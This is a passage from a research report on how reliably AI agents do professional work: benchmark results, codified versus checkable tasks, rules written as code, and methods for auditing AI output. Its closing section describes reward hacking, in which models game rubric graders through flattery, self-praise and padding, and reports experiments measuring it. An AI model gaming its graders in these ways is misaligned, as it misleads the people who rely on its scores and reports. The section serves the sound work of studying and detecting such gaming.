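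|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management consulting | 22.7% | 95.3% | 4.34 | 1.69 |
| Investment banking | 27.3% | 86.9% | 2.95 | 1.36 |
| Corporate law | 25.9% | 76.7% | 4.65 | 2.40 |

These results go against the prediction that AI does better at codified work. Consulting has the fewest written rules of the three professions and now has the highest score, while law has the most rules and the lowest score. The 19-point gap between them is too large to be due to chance, even with only 80 tasks per profession. Chance could explain the gaps between banking and the other two.

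The table shows the best model in each profession, but the professions rank in the same order for a single model. Gemini 4 Argon scored 76.7% in law, 81.9% in banking, and about 89% in consulting, the last figure inferred from its overall score.

Rubric length explains some of the pattern. If the checks were independent, the best legal score would correspond to passing 94.5% of them. At that rate, a system would complete about 85% of tasks with 2.95 checks, the banking average, which is close to the 87% that the best model achieved in banking. Adjusting for length hardly changes consulting's lead over law, because their rubrics are about equally long. The adjustment is only approximate for banking, because one check can cover a lot of work. Vidgen and colleagues point out that many banking tasks require a single figure that depends on many intermediate values.

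A more important reason for caution is that these tasks don't represent the part of consulting that depends on judgment. For version 1.1, experts audited every task to ensure that it had one correct answer. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, describes a consulting task from the first version in which the agent works out which employees of a food manufacturer are most ready for a digital training programme. The task has one correct answer if the files state how to measure readiness. The consultant's harder job may have been to decide whether the company needed the programme. The 95% result for consulting shows that AI can do well-specified analysis for consultants, but not that it can give sound strategic advice.

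Reliability also requires success on repeated attempts. GPT-6 Astra was the most consistent of the leading models in September, completing 56.3% of tasks in all four of its runs. No model scored higher than 68.6% on a single attempt, so requiring four successes lowered GPT-6 Astra's score by at most about 12 points. If it had had the same chance of success on every task, it would have completed no more than 22% of them in all four runs, so it must have succeeded repeatedly on many of the same tasks. Older models were much less consistent. In the first version, GPT-5.2 completed 40.0% of tasks at least once in eight attempts but only 11.0% on all eight.

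Much of the remaining inconsistency came from how models looked for facts, which an agent needs before a written rule can help it. Bennett and colleagues found that a model might find the detail it needed by searching the project's messages in one run, then not look for it in the next. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the messages in 93.1% of runs, whereas Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only about 15%, although their instructions said that useful information might be there. Both did considerably better when they searched.

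### Results for 44 occupations

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of work, with 1,320 tasks collected from professionals in 44 occupations, including accountants and auditors, lawyers, compliance officers, social workers and film editors. On a public subset of 220 tasks, experts from the relevant occupation compared an AI system's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. The main score is the share of comparisons in which they judged the AI's work to be as good or better.

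In the 2025 results, Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest overall score, at 47.6%. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can Already Do Some Work Tasks* reports its best and worst occupations:

| Occupation | Claude Opus 4.1's work as good or better |
|---|---|
| Counter and rental clerks | 81% |
| Shipping, receiving and inventory clerks | 76% |
| Accountants and auditors; lawyers; compliance officers | Between 17% and 76% |
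| Industrial engineers | 17% |
| Film and video editors | 17% |
| Audio and video technicians | 2% |

Accountants, lawyers and compliance officers appear at neither end of the list, so their scores fall in the range between. More exact figures would add little, because the public subset has only five tasks per occupation, and one unusual task can move a score by 20 points.

Codification does not explain the rest of the ranking well. Rental clerks, who follow fixed procedures, fit the prediction, but pharmacists and financial managers also work under detailed rules, and models struggled with their tasks. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that Claude matched or beat professionals on tasks from editors, whose work depends heavily on judgment. The strongest models also nearly matched professionals in the government sector, but that sector included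 social workers and recreation workers as well as compliance officers, so we can't tell from its score whether rules helped.

The format of the work may matter more. Audio and video technicians have to produce media files, which were difficult for language models in 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won 48% of comparisons on slide presentations but only 14% on plain text. Patwardhan and colleagues warn that the formats came from different occupations, so the test can't separate the effect of the format from the effect of the work.

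Overall scores have since risen well above these. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that GPT-5.4 matched or beat professionals in 83.0% of comparisons across all 44 occupations combined, up from 70.9% for GPT-5.2. The 2025 ranking of individual occupations may no longer hold.

### Other reasons why domains get different scores

Long tasks are harder, and some professions have more of them. GDPval's scores were highest for tasks that take a professional up to two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer. In the first version of APEX-Agents, experts estimated that the legal tasks took 76% longer than the banking tasks, so length could account for some of law's disadvantage.

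Other features of a test can affect scores more than task length does, however. When Brand and Burnham compared the two benchmarks in February 2026, the top score was 74% on GDPval, where tasks take about seven hours, and 30% on APEX-Agents, where they take about two. In GDPval the model receives only the files it needs, whereas an APEX-Agents project also contains duplicates and unfinished work on unrelated matters. APEX-Agents also fails any answer that misses one check, while a flawed GDPval answer can still win if the professional's version was worse.

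Scattered and missing facts lower scores even when the subject stays the same. Patwardhan and colleagues shortened GDPval's instructions to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find particular data. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

The reverse happened in accounting. In *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, Barton (2026) had 12 junior accountants attempt simplified, clearly specified versions of four APEX-Accounting tasks. They averaged about 37%. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and took less than ten minutes each time. On the full benchmark, the best model in July had fully completed fewer than one task in ten. The models and the selection of tasks differ, so the comparison isn't controlled, but the accounting rules were much the same. Shorter tasks and clearer instructions probably explain most of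 the improvement.

The amount of public text also varies between domains. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained Codex, an early programming model, on 159 gigabytes of Python code. Tax authorities publish their rules, forms and worked examples. Diplomats keep many of their negotiating records secret. If AI does better at tax than at diplomacy, the cause could be tax's codified rules or the larger amount of public text about tax.

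The most serious problem for testing whether codification predicts reliability is that benchmark designers choose tasks they can grade. Every benchmark in Brand and Burnham's review gives the agent one well-defined request, with no chance to ask what the client wants and no need to consider the organisation's wider strategy. This leaves out more of the work in a judgment-heavy profession than in one governed by rules. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) gives the example of a lawyer who may have to talk to a client before deciding that a legal brief is the right approach, whereas GDPval's tasks start after that decision.

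Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of 50 simulated tax projects, tests some of this judgment in a codified field. In one case, a client named Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and wants to know whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. US homeowners can usually exclude up to $250,000 of gain from tax if they lived in the property for at least two of the five years before the sale. The agent correctly found that Anna would meet this requirement on either date, but it didn't warn her that she would stop meeting it around the end of August 2027. The rule determines that deadline exactly, but it takes judgment to realise that a client whose sale might be delayed needs to know about it.

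Test designers can also make professions look more alike than they are. The experts who wrote the first APEX-Agents tasks tried them on leading models and then made them harder. If bankers, consultants and lawyers all revised their tasks until the models usually failed, the models would get similar scores in each profession, regardless of how codified it was. In January, the best scores in the three professions were within five points of each other.

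Some work hardly appears in these comparisons. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* found that only 208 of 923 occupations had at least one task with five or more benchmark prompts. These included 5 of the 7 legal occupations but only 9 of the 62 in education and library work. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) introduce a harder test covering finance, law, software and other fields, on which the best model scores 12%. They deliberately leave out government, so the test provides no score for policy work.

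### Codification or checkability

AI may do well in codified fields because answers there are easy to check. Checkability, meaning how easy the task is to oversee, could improve performance during training, when developers can reward a model for attempts that pass the check. It could also help while an agent is working, because it can test and correct its answer before anyone else sees it.

Software is the strongest evidence for this explanation. No statute determines how to write a program, but programmers can run tests to find out whether it works. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the best performance on SWE-bench Verified, where models repair real software faults and tests check the repairs, rose from about 60% of the human baseline in 2024 to nearly 100% in 2025. In the same report, models scored between 60% and 90% on tests of tax, mortgage processing, corporate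 finance and legal reasoning. The methods differ, so the scores can't be compared directly, but software clearly became one of AI's strongest domains without a legal code.

Differences within software also fit this pattern. Michels and colleagues found that AI generated code reliably but was weaker at detecting faults, and that its documentation was hard to audit. Tests can show that new code works in particular cases, but no simple test can confirm that a reviewer has found every fault. This evidence is less firm because their review also describes skilled programmers using AI to find deep vulnerabilities that earlier tools had missed.

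In bookkeeping, by contrast, written rules settle most entries, but models still failed most of the full APEX-Accounting tasks. Records can be incomplete or conflict with one another, and a ledger can balance even when an expense is in the wrong month, so the agent has no quick test that would reveal its mistake. A partial test can even do harm. In Tumpati and colleagues' accounting experiment, showing Claude Haiku 4.5 the discrepancies in its totals made it much less likely to report contradictory documents.

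A defender of codification could reply that rules often make an answer checkable. A reviewer can recompute a tax bill only because the law fixes the amount. Software tests similarly define in advance what a program must do, and a project's maintainers decide which tests count. On this view, software is highly codified even though no legislature wrote its rules. Checkability would then be the way codification helps, not a rival explanation.

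The tax-return experiment by Han and colleagues supports this reply. GPT-6 did far better when it translated the tax rules into a program, and most of the improvement came with the first draft, before the model had checked any results. But GPT-6 probably learned to write code that well partly by training on programs that developers could test, so checkability may have helped indirectly.

In forecasting and chess, no rule determines the right answer, but a clear result seems to have been enough for AI to do well. There is no equally good example of AI excelling at codified work whose results are hard to check. The evidence so far therefore favours checkability over codification as a predictor of reliability, but only modestly, because forecasting and bookkeeping also differ in task length, available data and grading.

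### A study that could separate them

Neither APEX-Agents nor GDPval rates its tasks for codification or checkability. A better study would rate tasks on both and deliberately include some that are high on one and low on the other.

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Rules settle the answer | Calculate the tax on a stated income | Assign an expense to the correct month from conflicting records |
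| Rules leave the answer open | Find a shorter route for a delivery van | Advise a minister whether to accept a ceasefire |

Both explanations predict that AI will do well on the tax calculation and poorly on the ceasefire advice. But AI should do better on tasks like the expense than on tasks like the delivery route if codification matters more, and the reverse if checkability matters more.

Before any model attempted a task, several experts would independently rate how codified it is, using the four questions about rules, authority, facts and outcomes. The researchers would then measure how closely the ratings agreed. Checkability is easier to measure directly. The researchers could give reviewers a mix of correct answers and answers with planted errors, then record how accurately and quickly the reviewers told them apart. Where no single answer is correct, a separate panel would first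 have to agree on some clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable answers.

The researchers would then match tasks across the four groups on length, number of files, rubric length and output format. They should time professionals rather than estimate how long the tasks take. When Vidgen and colleagues had experts complete 96 tasks, the tasks took 1.37 hours on average, compared with an estimate of 1.70. The researchers should include tasks from each profession in at least two groups, so that they don't mistake a difference between lawyers and consultants for an effect of codification. They should also fix the set of tasks before running any model, to avoid selecting tasks that are hard for models.

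All four groups need the same grading method. Blind comparison with a professional's work would suit them all, but GDPval's expert graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time, so each response would need several graders. For tasks with a known answer, the researchers could also grade responses against it to see whether the experts had been too lenient.

Each model would attempt every task eight times. The researchers could then estimate

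logit(*P*) = α + β₁*C* + β₂*K* + β₃*CK* + β₄ log(*H*)

where *P* is the probability of success, *C* is the codification rating, *K* is the checkability score and *H* is the number of hours a professional needs. The logit, ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)), converts a probability to a scale without upper or lower limits. β₁ and β₂ measure the separate effects of codification and checkability, and β₃ measures whether each matters more when the other is high. The full analysis would also allow for differences between individual tasks, professions and models.

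Such a study would need roughly 660 tasks, half codified and half uncodified, to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference in success rates between the two kinds if models succeed about 70% of the time. APEX-Agents has 240. Repeated attempts would show how consistent a model is on each task, but they can't replace a wider range of tasks.

If rules help by making answers checkable, even a large study of this kind could find β₁ close to zero when codification was the original cause. An experiment could resolve this by varying codification and checkability separately. Researchers could invent a tax for a fictional country, so that no model had seen it in training, and write it both as precise rules and as a broad standard such as "a fair contribution". For each version, they would give half of the agents a tool that reports whether a proposed answer is acceptable, and limit how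 often each agent can use it. An expert panel would set the acceptable range for the standard, and the researchers would give the precise rules an equally wide tolerance so that neither version was easier to satisfy by luck. Checkability would matter in its own right if the tool helped under both versions, and so would codification if precise rules helped agents that had no tool.

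## Auditing AI output and deciding how much to review

Written rules often make an AI system's work easier to check than to redo. Suppose a system drafts a memo telling a client that she will owe no tax on the sale of her home. A reviewer can look up the provision the memo cites, check that it supports the advice and applied on the date of the sale, recompute the gain, and look for conditions the memo left out. Software does some of these checks far better than others.

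### From the citation to the missing condition

Checking that a source exists is the easiest step to automate, because a program can look up the citation in a database of statutes and cases. A person should check any citation the program can't find, since a real case may be missing from that database or listed under another name.

A cited source may be real but not support the claim. Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, built a checker that compares AI-drafted German reports on damaged medical devices with their source material. It checks dates, numbers and identifiers with fixed matching rules, which treat 2024-11-03 and 03.11.2024 as the same date. It checks ordinary sentences by measuring how similar they are to the source in wording and meaning. In tests with planted errors, it caught 83% of the invented dates, numbers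 and identifiers and 72% of the invented statements. Similarity is a weak guide to truth, because "the court allowed the deduction" closely resembles "the court disallowed the deduction". A qualified person still has to read the passages the advice depends on.

The source also has to be the law that applied on the date in question. Software can fetch the right version where an official publisher keeps every dated text, as South Korea's does, but the main text may not contain every rule that applied. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) examines Korea's rules for classifying companies as small or medium-sized enterprises. New size limits took effect in 2015, but a transitional provision let companies that had qualified under the old rules keep their status until 31 March 2018. A checker that used only the main text would have wrongly rejected some of these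 companies. Bae compared the results of a coded version of the rules with the status that listed companies disclosed in their annual reports. Adding the transitional provision raised agreement from 83–86% to 89–90%.

Applying out-of-date law also causes errors. Bae found that using the previous year's US income tax rules changed the tax by at least 1% on half of the returns.

Recalculation is easy to automate once someone has programmed the rule, but it doesn't test the inputs. If the agent took the wrong purchase price from a contract, software that reuses that price will reproduce the wrong gain. A recalculation should start from the original documents, not from the agent's worksheet.

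Omissions are the hardest errors to see because nothing on the page is wrong. The home-sale memo might correctly quote the exclusion for owners who lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale, as in Surge AI's example of Anna's condo, but omit a later paragraph of the same section of the tax code. That paragraph withdraws the exclusion if the seller used it on another home within the past two years. A client who had done so would normally owe tax, yet the memo's citation, quotation and arithmetic would all pass a check.

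Software also has difficulty detecting omissions. Sigloch and Benzmüller explain that their checker can compare an invented sentence with the source, but has to infer an omission from a poor match. It caught only 65% of omitted statements, its lowest rate, compared with 72% of invented ones, though with 100 tests of each kind this difference could be chance. But it caught 90% of omitted dates, numbers and identifiers, and every missing item on a list of required inputs.

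A reviewer can find omissions much more easily with a list of what should be there, and a statute's conditions can serve as one. But the list won't cover everything a client needs to know. Anna met every condition on both dates she asked about, so a checklist would not have prompted a warning that she would later stop qualifying.

### Rules that return a value, a conflict or nothing

Statutes usually state a general rule first and its exceptions later, sometimes pages later. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021), in *Catala*, describe a programming language that they designed around this pattern. A rule in Catala has the form

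⟨*e*₁, …, *e*ₙ | *j* :– *c*⟩

where *c* is the result under the general rule, *j* is the condition for applying it, and the *e*s are exceptions. The program tries the exceptions first. If exactly one applies, it returns that exception's value. If none applies and *j* is true, it returns *c*. It reports a conflict if two or more exceptions apply, and returns an empty result if there is no applicable exception and *j* is false.

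The $250,000 cap on the US home-sale exclusion rises to $500,000 for married couples who file jointly and meet certain conditions:

cap = ⟨qualifying joint return :– $500,000 | true :– $250,000⟩

A single seller with a gain of $400,000 can exclude $250,000 and owes tax on the other $150,000. A qualifying couple with the same gain owes nothing.

Suppose lawmakers added an exception that set the cap at $300,000 for homes the owner had once rented out, but didn't say which exception prevails. A qualifying couple who had rented out their home would meet both exceptions, and the program would report a conflict. Suppose instead that the general rule covered only homes sold for cash. A single owner who swapped her home for another would meet neither the rule nor the exception, and the program would return an empty result. In both cases the text doesn't settle the answer, so someone has to exercise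 judgment. A coding mistake, such as forgetting to mark a rule as an exception, can produce the same errors, so the programmer should rule that out first.

A value can also depend on judgment that someone exercised before the program ran. For example, whether a house was the seller's "principal residence" is an input, and the answer may be unclear for a person with two homes. *Machina Pauliana* (2026) describes a system for Dutch insolvency law that separates applying the rules from determining the inputs. Its developers wrote the Catala program by hand and use a language model only to supply the inputs. A reviewer who trusts the program can then concentrate on the inputs.

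Writing law as code can also expose mistakes in existing software. Merigoux and colleagues translated France's entire family-benefit calculation, which draws on 27 articles of the Social Security Code, into code. Their results matched those of the government's online simulator wherever they could compare the two. The simulator didn't cover children in the custody of social services, so the researchers turned to its source code, part of an open project called OpenFisca, and found an unrelated mistake. The law exempts single-child families in overseas territories from the income cap on the benefit, but OpenFisca had left out the exemption. The project corrected its code after the researchers reported the error.

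Close reading of the code found this error, which comparing results had missed. Heydari and Leowald place the bug in the benefit agency's production software, but Merigoux and colleagues' detailed account places it in OpenFisca, so the bug isn't evidence that any family received the wrong amount.

### Translating law into code

Heydari and Leowald propose using a language model to translate statutes and precedents into an extended version of Catala. A small separate program would then check that every possible set of facts produces an answer and that no rules conflict. It could also prove general properties, such as that the tax owed is never negative, by showing that no counterexample exists. Heydari and Leowald have not yet tested the design against other legal AI systems.

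The weak point is the translation of the statute into code. If the model wrote the $250,000 cap as $25,000, the program would still answer every case without a conflict and never produce a negative tax, so the checker would approve it. Single sellers with large gains would then get the wrong tax. To reduce this risk, Heydari and Leowald suggest testing the code on worked examples from legal commentaries. They also suggest generating many more test inputs automatically, though someone would still need to know the right answer for each, and printing the code beside the statute so that experts could compare the two.

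That last safeguard depends on experts noticing mistakes. Merigoux and colleagues reversed a comparison sign in Catala code for the US home-sale rule, then showed the code to 18 French law students with no programming experience. After a briefing and a question session, seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law says, but five of those seven had not spotted the error. The researchers found this encouraging after a two-hour introduction, and lawyers who know US tax law would probably do better.

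Early tests of using AI to translate policy into code gave mixed results. *AI-Powered Rules as Code* (2025), from Georgetown University's Beeck Center, tested ChatGPT, Gemini and GPT-4o on the rules for SNAP (food assistance) and Medicaid (health insurance) in seven US states. Researchers asked the models to answer eligibility questions in some experiments and to produce structured rules or software in others. Digital Government Hub's summary reports that the models translated policy into code better when the prompts were detailed and the policy logic was simple, and it recommends that people review the output.

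Heydari and Leowald cite a 2025 test in which 88.8% of GPT-4.1's Catala code for French tax law was valid. Valid code follows the language's grammar, but it can still encode the law incorrectly. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) includes a harder test, where models had to translate both the tax rules and the facts of a case without worked examples. The smaller models solved at most a handful of cases. All the larger ones solved at least 10%, and OpenAI's o3 did better with this method than with any other.

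Newer models are much better at translation, at least for tax forms, which are more concrete than statutes. In tests by Han and colleagues, GPT-6 wrote a faultless program. Their results for GPT-5.5 show how much the method of finding errors can matter. Its first draft got 17.5% of returns right. Debugging the program as a whole raised this to only 37.5%, while repairing it box by box raised it to 95%. For Opus 5.5, debugging the whole program worked better.

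Such tests need a reliable answer key, and often the person who wrote the key also decided what the law means. If that person misread the law, code with the same misreading gets full marks. Bae avoided this by using 10,901 yearly disclosures from Korean companies as the key. Four language models wrote coded versions of the Korean rules. For three of them, Bae's method of finding the relevant provisions appeared to help less when the code was checked against the disclosures than when it was checked against Bae's own reading of the law. On a disputed part of the transitional provision, the disclosures matched Bae's reading in 130 of the 189 cases where two readings gave different answers. The disclosures are good evidence of how companies apply the law, but companies can misread it too.

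Most organisations can't yet download an official program for the rules they work under. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) traces the government practice of writing rules as code to New Zealand in 2018. France's tax administration has since used Catala for part of its tax law, but most projects elsewhere are still pilots, mostly in areas such as benefit eligibility and tax calculation.

Coded rules can also be used to check the reasons given for a decision. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) describes a system for California's food benefits that compares the county's decision and explanation with the rules and the applicant's circumstances. This could catch a refusal whose stated reason has no basis in the rules.

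### How far graders agree

When no program can check an answer, a person or a model judge has to grade it. How much graders agree depends heavily on what they have to decide.

For APEX-Accounting, Benchek and colleagues had three experts mark 1,687 rubric checks on AI bookkeeping, then compared a model judge with the majority vote. The judge matched the majority on 97.1% of checks. Any two experts agreed on 92.8%, and all three agreed on 89.2%. The average expert therefore disagreed with the majority on about 3.6% of checks, compared with 2.9% for the judge. On these narrow questions, the judge was about as reliable as one expert.

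An all-pass score is less certain than the 97% suggests, because even a small error rate adds up over many checks. If its errors were independent, the judge would get at least one check wrong on about a third of average-length tasks.

Agreement was lower in GDPval, where graders compare whole pieces of work. Patwardhan and colleagues trained a model to make these comparisons, and it agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Policy advice seems at least as hard to grade, given the weak agreement over Edwards and colleagues' care and child-protection recommendations.

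Low agreement with people does not always mean that a model did worse. For *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues had three trained people and five language models label 2,560 messages that teachers had sent to an AI platform, using a set of 72 labels. Many of the labels required inferring a teacher's purpose. An education expert then compared pairs of answers without knowing who had produced them. In human–model pairs where the expert had a preference, the expert chose the human's answer 51.5% of the time and the model's 48.5%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

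| Work graded | Agreement between people | Agreement between models and people |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping checks | 92.8% | 97.1% (one judge, against the majority) |
| Professional work in GDPval | 71% | 66% |
| Labels for teachers' messages | 0.52 | 0.30 |

The last row gives the number of labels both chose as a share of those either chose, so it isn't comparable with the percentages above it. In the first two rows, the more specific question produced much higher agreement. But the bookkeeping figures don't show whether the experts wrote the right checks.

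### Review time and missed errors

Reviewing AI work can take a large share of the time it saves. On GDPval's public tasks, experts took an average of 109 minutes to assess the work, while doing a task took a professional 404 minutes. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the time needed when an expert tries the model once and redoes the task if the result isn't good enough:

*T* = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*

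Here *M* is the model's running time, *R* is the review time, *H* is the time a person needs to do the task, and *w* is the share of outputs that the expert accepts. The estimate of *w* is the rate at which the model's work beat a professional's. For GPT-5 in 2025, this was 39%, so *T* was about 360 minutes, only 11% less than *H*. If *M* is negligible, the expert saves time only by accepting more than 27% of outputs.

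As models improve, review takes up a larger share of the time spent on a task. GPT-5.4 later scored 83% on GDPval. If experts accepted its outputs at that rate, the average task would take about three hours, with more than half of that spent on review. Speeding up review would then save more time than improving the model further.

Sigloch and Benzmüller saw a similar shift when one expert wrote three damage reports with their system and three without it. Writing time halved and research time fell by a third, but final review took twice as long. The overall saving was 30%. This is only a rough indication because the sample was so small.

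The GDPval formula assumes that the reviewer recognises every unacceptable output, and it leaves out the cost of a disastrous mistake. When other experts examined tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to the professional, about 3% of their ratings were "catastrophic", a category that includes giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud.

There is little good evidence on how often professionals miss errors in AI work. One of the two best clues here is that experts rarely departed from the majority when asked whether a bookkeeping answer met one specific check. The other is that five of the seven law students who certified the tax code missed its planted error. The groups and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but specific questions are probably safer than asking someone to approve a whole document. An organisation can measure its own reviewers by planting known errors in a sample of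 the work they review. If they catch 40 of 80, their detection rate is about 50%, with a margin of error of 11 percentage points.

### Checking work that rests on judgment

Reviewers can check a policy memo claim by claim, finding the evidence for each factual statement and marking the statements it doesn't support. This works well for a trade figure or a quotation from a treaty. It won't show whether the recommendation follows from the evidence or whether the author picked only the favourable evidence. For example, every sentence in a memo in favour of sanctions could be accurate even if the memo left out the last three times sanctions failed.

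A required structure can catch some of these omissions. Heydari and Leowald cite the US Constitution's Commerce Clause, which lets Congress regulate commerce between states. One part of the legal test has five factors, including whether the regulated activity is economic. Their proposed checker would confirm that an analysis addresses all five in the right order, but a lawyer would still have to judge whether the activity is economic.

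Review by several experts catches individual slips and shows where a question is open, but it is less useful against mistakes the experts share. In Liu and colleagues' study of teachers' messages, the human coders agreed fairly well on when to use a label for teaching English language skills. In disputed cases, an independent expert endorsed that label 61% of the time when a model had applied it and 30% of the time when a person had. The coders had apparently learned to use the label too narrowly. But only one expert judged these cases, and another might have agreed with the coders. A reviewer with different training is more likely to expose a shared assumption than another member of the same team would be.

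Pozniak and Sania propose splitting foreign-policy work into bounded tasks, each with its own output and tests, and then having people recombine the tasks. They mean this mainly for evaluating AI systems, but an office could audit its daily work the same way.

| Task | Output | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Map the parties | Each side's interests and constraints | Sources, stated uncertainty, missing parties |
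| Look for signs of escalation | Risk assessment linked to evidence | False alarms, whether confidence matches results |
| Generate options | Menu of policies | Legality, trade-offs, less escalatory alternatives |
| Review a draft agreement | Flagged clauses and obligations | Accurate citations, ambiguous wording |
| Monitor compliance | Assessment and unresolved issues | Conflicting sources, consistency over time |

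At each stage, responsibility returns to an accountable official. Some of these tasks are much more codified than the negotiation as a whole. A signed agreement, for instance, lists many of the obligations that a monitor has to track.

Reviewing each part separately doesn't check whether the parts fit together. The map of the parties might be based on the assumption that a rival wants a settlement, and the escalation assessment on the assumption that it is playing for time. Each part could then pass its own review, and the final plan would still be incoherent. Splitting the work also doesn't determine which goals matter most. Pozniak and Sania recommend comparing people working alone, models working alone and the two together, which would help show whether recombining the parts works in practice.

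### How many outputs to review

An organisation with thousands of AI outputs has to decide which ones deserve a person's time. Reviewing an output is worthwhile when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *R*

where *p* is the chance that it contains a serious error, *d* is the chance that the reviewer catches the error, *L* is the loss if the error gets through, and *R* is now the cost of the review. In GDPval, a review cost an average of $86 at typical wages. With a 1% error rate and a reviewer who catches half of all errors, that review pays for itself only if an error would cost more than $17,200. This could easily be true of a merger memo but probably not of a routine expense claim.

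A random sample can show whether *p* is acceptably low. If the reviewer catches a share *d* of errors, the chance of finding none in *n* outputs is (1 − *dp*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this chance has to be 5% or less, so

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *dp*)

If a reviewer who catches every error finds none in 299 outputs, this shows with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. A reviewer who misses half the errors would see them in only 0.5% of outputs when the true rate is 1%, so the required sample grows to 598.

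| Error rate to rule out | Clean outputs needed, reviewer catches every error | Clean outputs needed, reviewer catches half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

These numbers apply only if the reviewer finds no errors. A perfect reviewer who finds one error would need to have planned a sample of 473 outputs, rather than 299, to support the same 1% limit.

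Review time depends heavily on how easy the work is to check. At 109 minutes each, 299 reviews take about 543 hours and 598 take about 1,086. A program could recompute the tax on 598 returns in minutes, but someone would still have to confirm that the inputs were right.

To estimate an error rate, having one person review more outputs takes less work than having two people review each output. If one reviewer misses half the errors, ruling out a 1% error rate takes a sample of 598 outputs. Adding a second reviewer who also misses half, independently of the first, would reduce the share missed to a quarter and the sample to 398, but would require 796 separate reviews. A second reviewer is more useful on a single important output, where the aim is to catch an error before it does harm.

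The sample must come from the same system and kind of work as the outputs it is used to judge. An update to the model can introduce new errors, so earlier reviews may no longer apply. An overall result can also hide a weak area, such as Claude Opus 5.5's handling of the medical expense deduction. If only ten of 299 clean returns claimed that deduction, the error rate on such returns could still be as high as 26%, so the office should sample them separately.

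A model's stated confidence can help reviewers decide which outputs to check, but only after they test whether it tracks accuracy. In the study of teachers' messages, Claude Opus 4.8's labels matched the human coders' 17% of the time when its confidence was lowest and 83% of the time when it was at least 0.9. Gemini 3.5 Flash's agreement with the coders barely changed between confidence levels of 0.5 and 0.9, so a cut-off in that range would barely help separate good labels from bad ones.

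For judgment work, the office first has to define an error that reviewers can recognise, such as a misquoted source or a missing legal constraint. If reviewers then found no misquoted sources in a sample of 299 policy memos, the office could conclude that fewer than 1% of memos misquote a source, but it would not know how often their recommendations are wrong.

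## Testing whether written rules make reward hacking harder

Developers can train a model on many of the same checks that reviewers use, such as recalculations and rubrics. Training puts much more strain on a check than review does, because a training run can produce a million answers and reinforces the ones that score best. Those include any answers that score well only because the grading is flawed.

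A model can exploit the grading by producing output that scores well but fails the standard the grader was meant to apply, such as a tax memo that mentions every item on a checklist but gives the wrong advice. It can also exploit the rules themselves by obeying their text while defeating their purpose, as a tax shelter does. Written rules give a grader something definite to check, but anyone who wants to avoid them can also see exactly what they require.

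### Training on checkable answers and on rubrics

The simplest training method uses problems with checkable answers. The model attempts each problem several times, a program compares each final answer with the known one, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Mathematics and programming suit this method, as would calculating the tax on a stated income.

Most professional work has no single answer for a program to match, so developers can use a rubric and a model judge instead. If *w*ₖ is the weight of check *k*, and *g*ₖ is 1 when the judge decides that the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

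*R* = Σ *w*ₖ*g*ₖ / Σ *w*ₖ

Suppose a rubric for a memo on a home sale awards 5 points for citing the right exclusion, 3 for applying the residence test and 2 for asking about earlier sales. A memo with only the first two scores 0.8. If it also cites an invented court case, it still scores 0.8 unless the rubric has a check for false statements.

Rubrics do help graders. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared them with a judge's single overall rating as a training signal. The best rubric method improved results by up to 31% on HealthBench, a medical test with rubrics written by doctors. Rubrics also made smaller judges more accurate and the results less dependent on the judge's size. This fits the evidence from bookkeeping and GDPval that graders do better with specific questions.

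According to *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models trained on checkable answers mostly exploit explicit rules, while models trained on rubrics learn flattery, self-praise and padding. A program written only to pass its tests is fairly easy to recognise once someone reads it, but padding is harder to spot because it can look like thoroughness.

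### Wrong credit and missing checks

A rubric score can rise without the work improving because the judge gives credit that an answer doesn't deserve, or because the rubric leaves out something important. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to separate these causes. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to answer medical and scientific questions, with one model judge supplying the reward. Three stronger judges from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the same answers against the same rubrics, but their marks were not used in training.

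To measure wrong credit, the researchers looked at the model's answers after every 25 rounds of training. They took the checks that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated what share, by weight, all three reference judges rejected. They repeated this with a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B.

| Training judge | Field | Agreement with reference judges | New credit that all three rejected | Change in overall quality, judged without the rubric (seven-point scale) |
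|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 83% | Rose from 39% to 65% | −2.26 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 76% | Rose from 63% to 75% | −1.65 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92% | 15% to 21% throughout | −0.95 |
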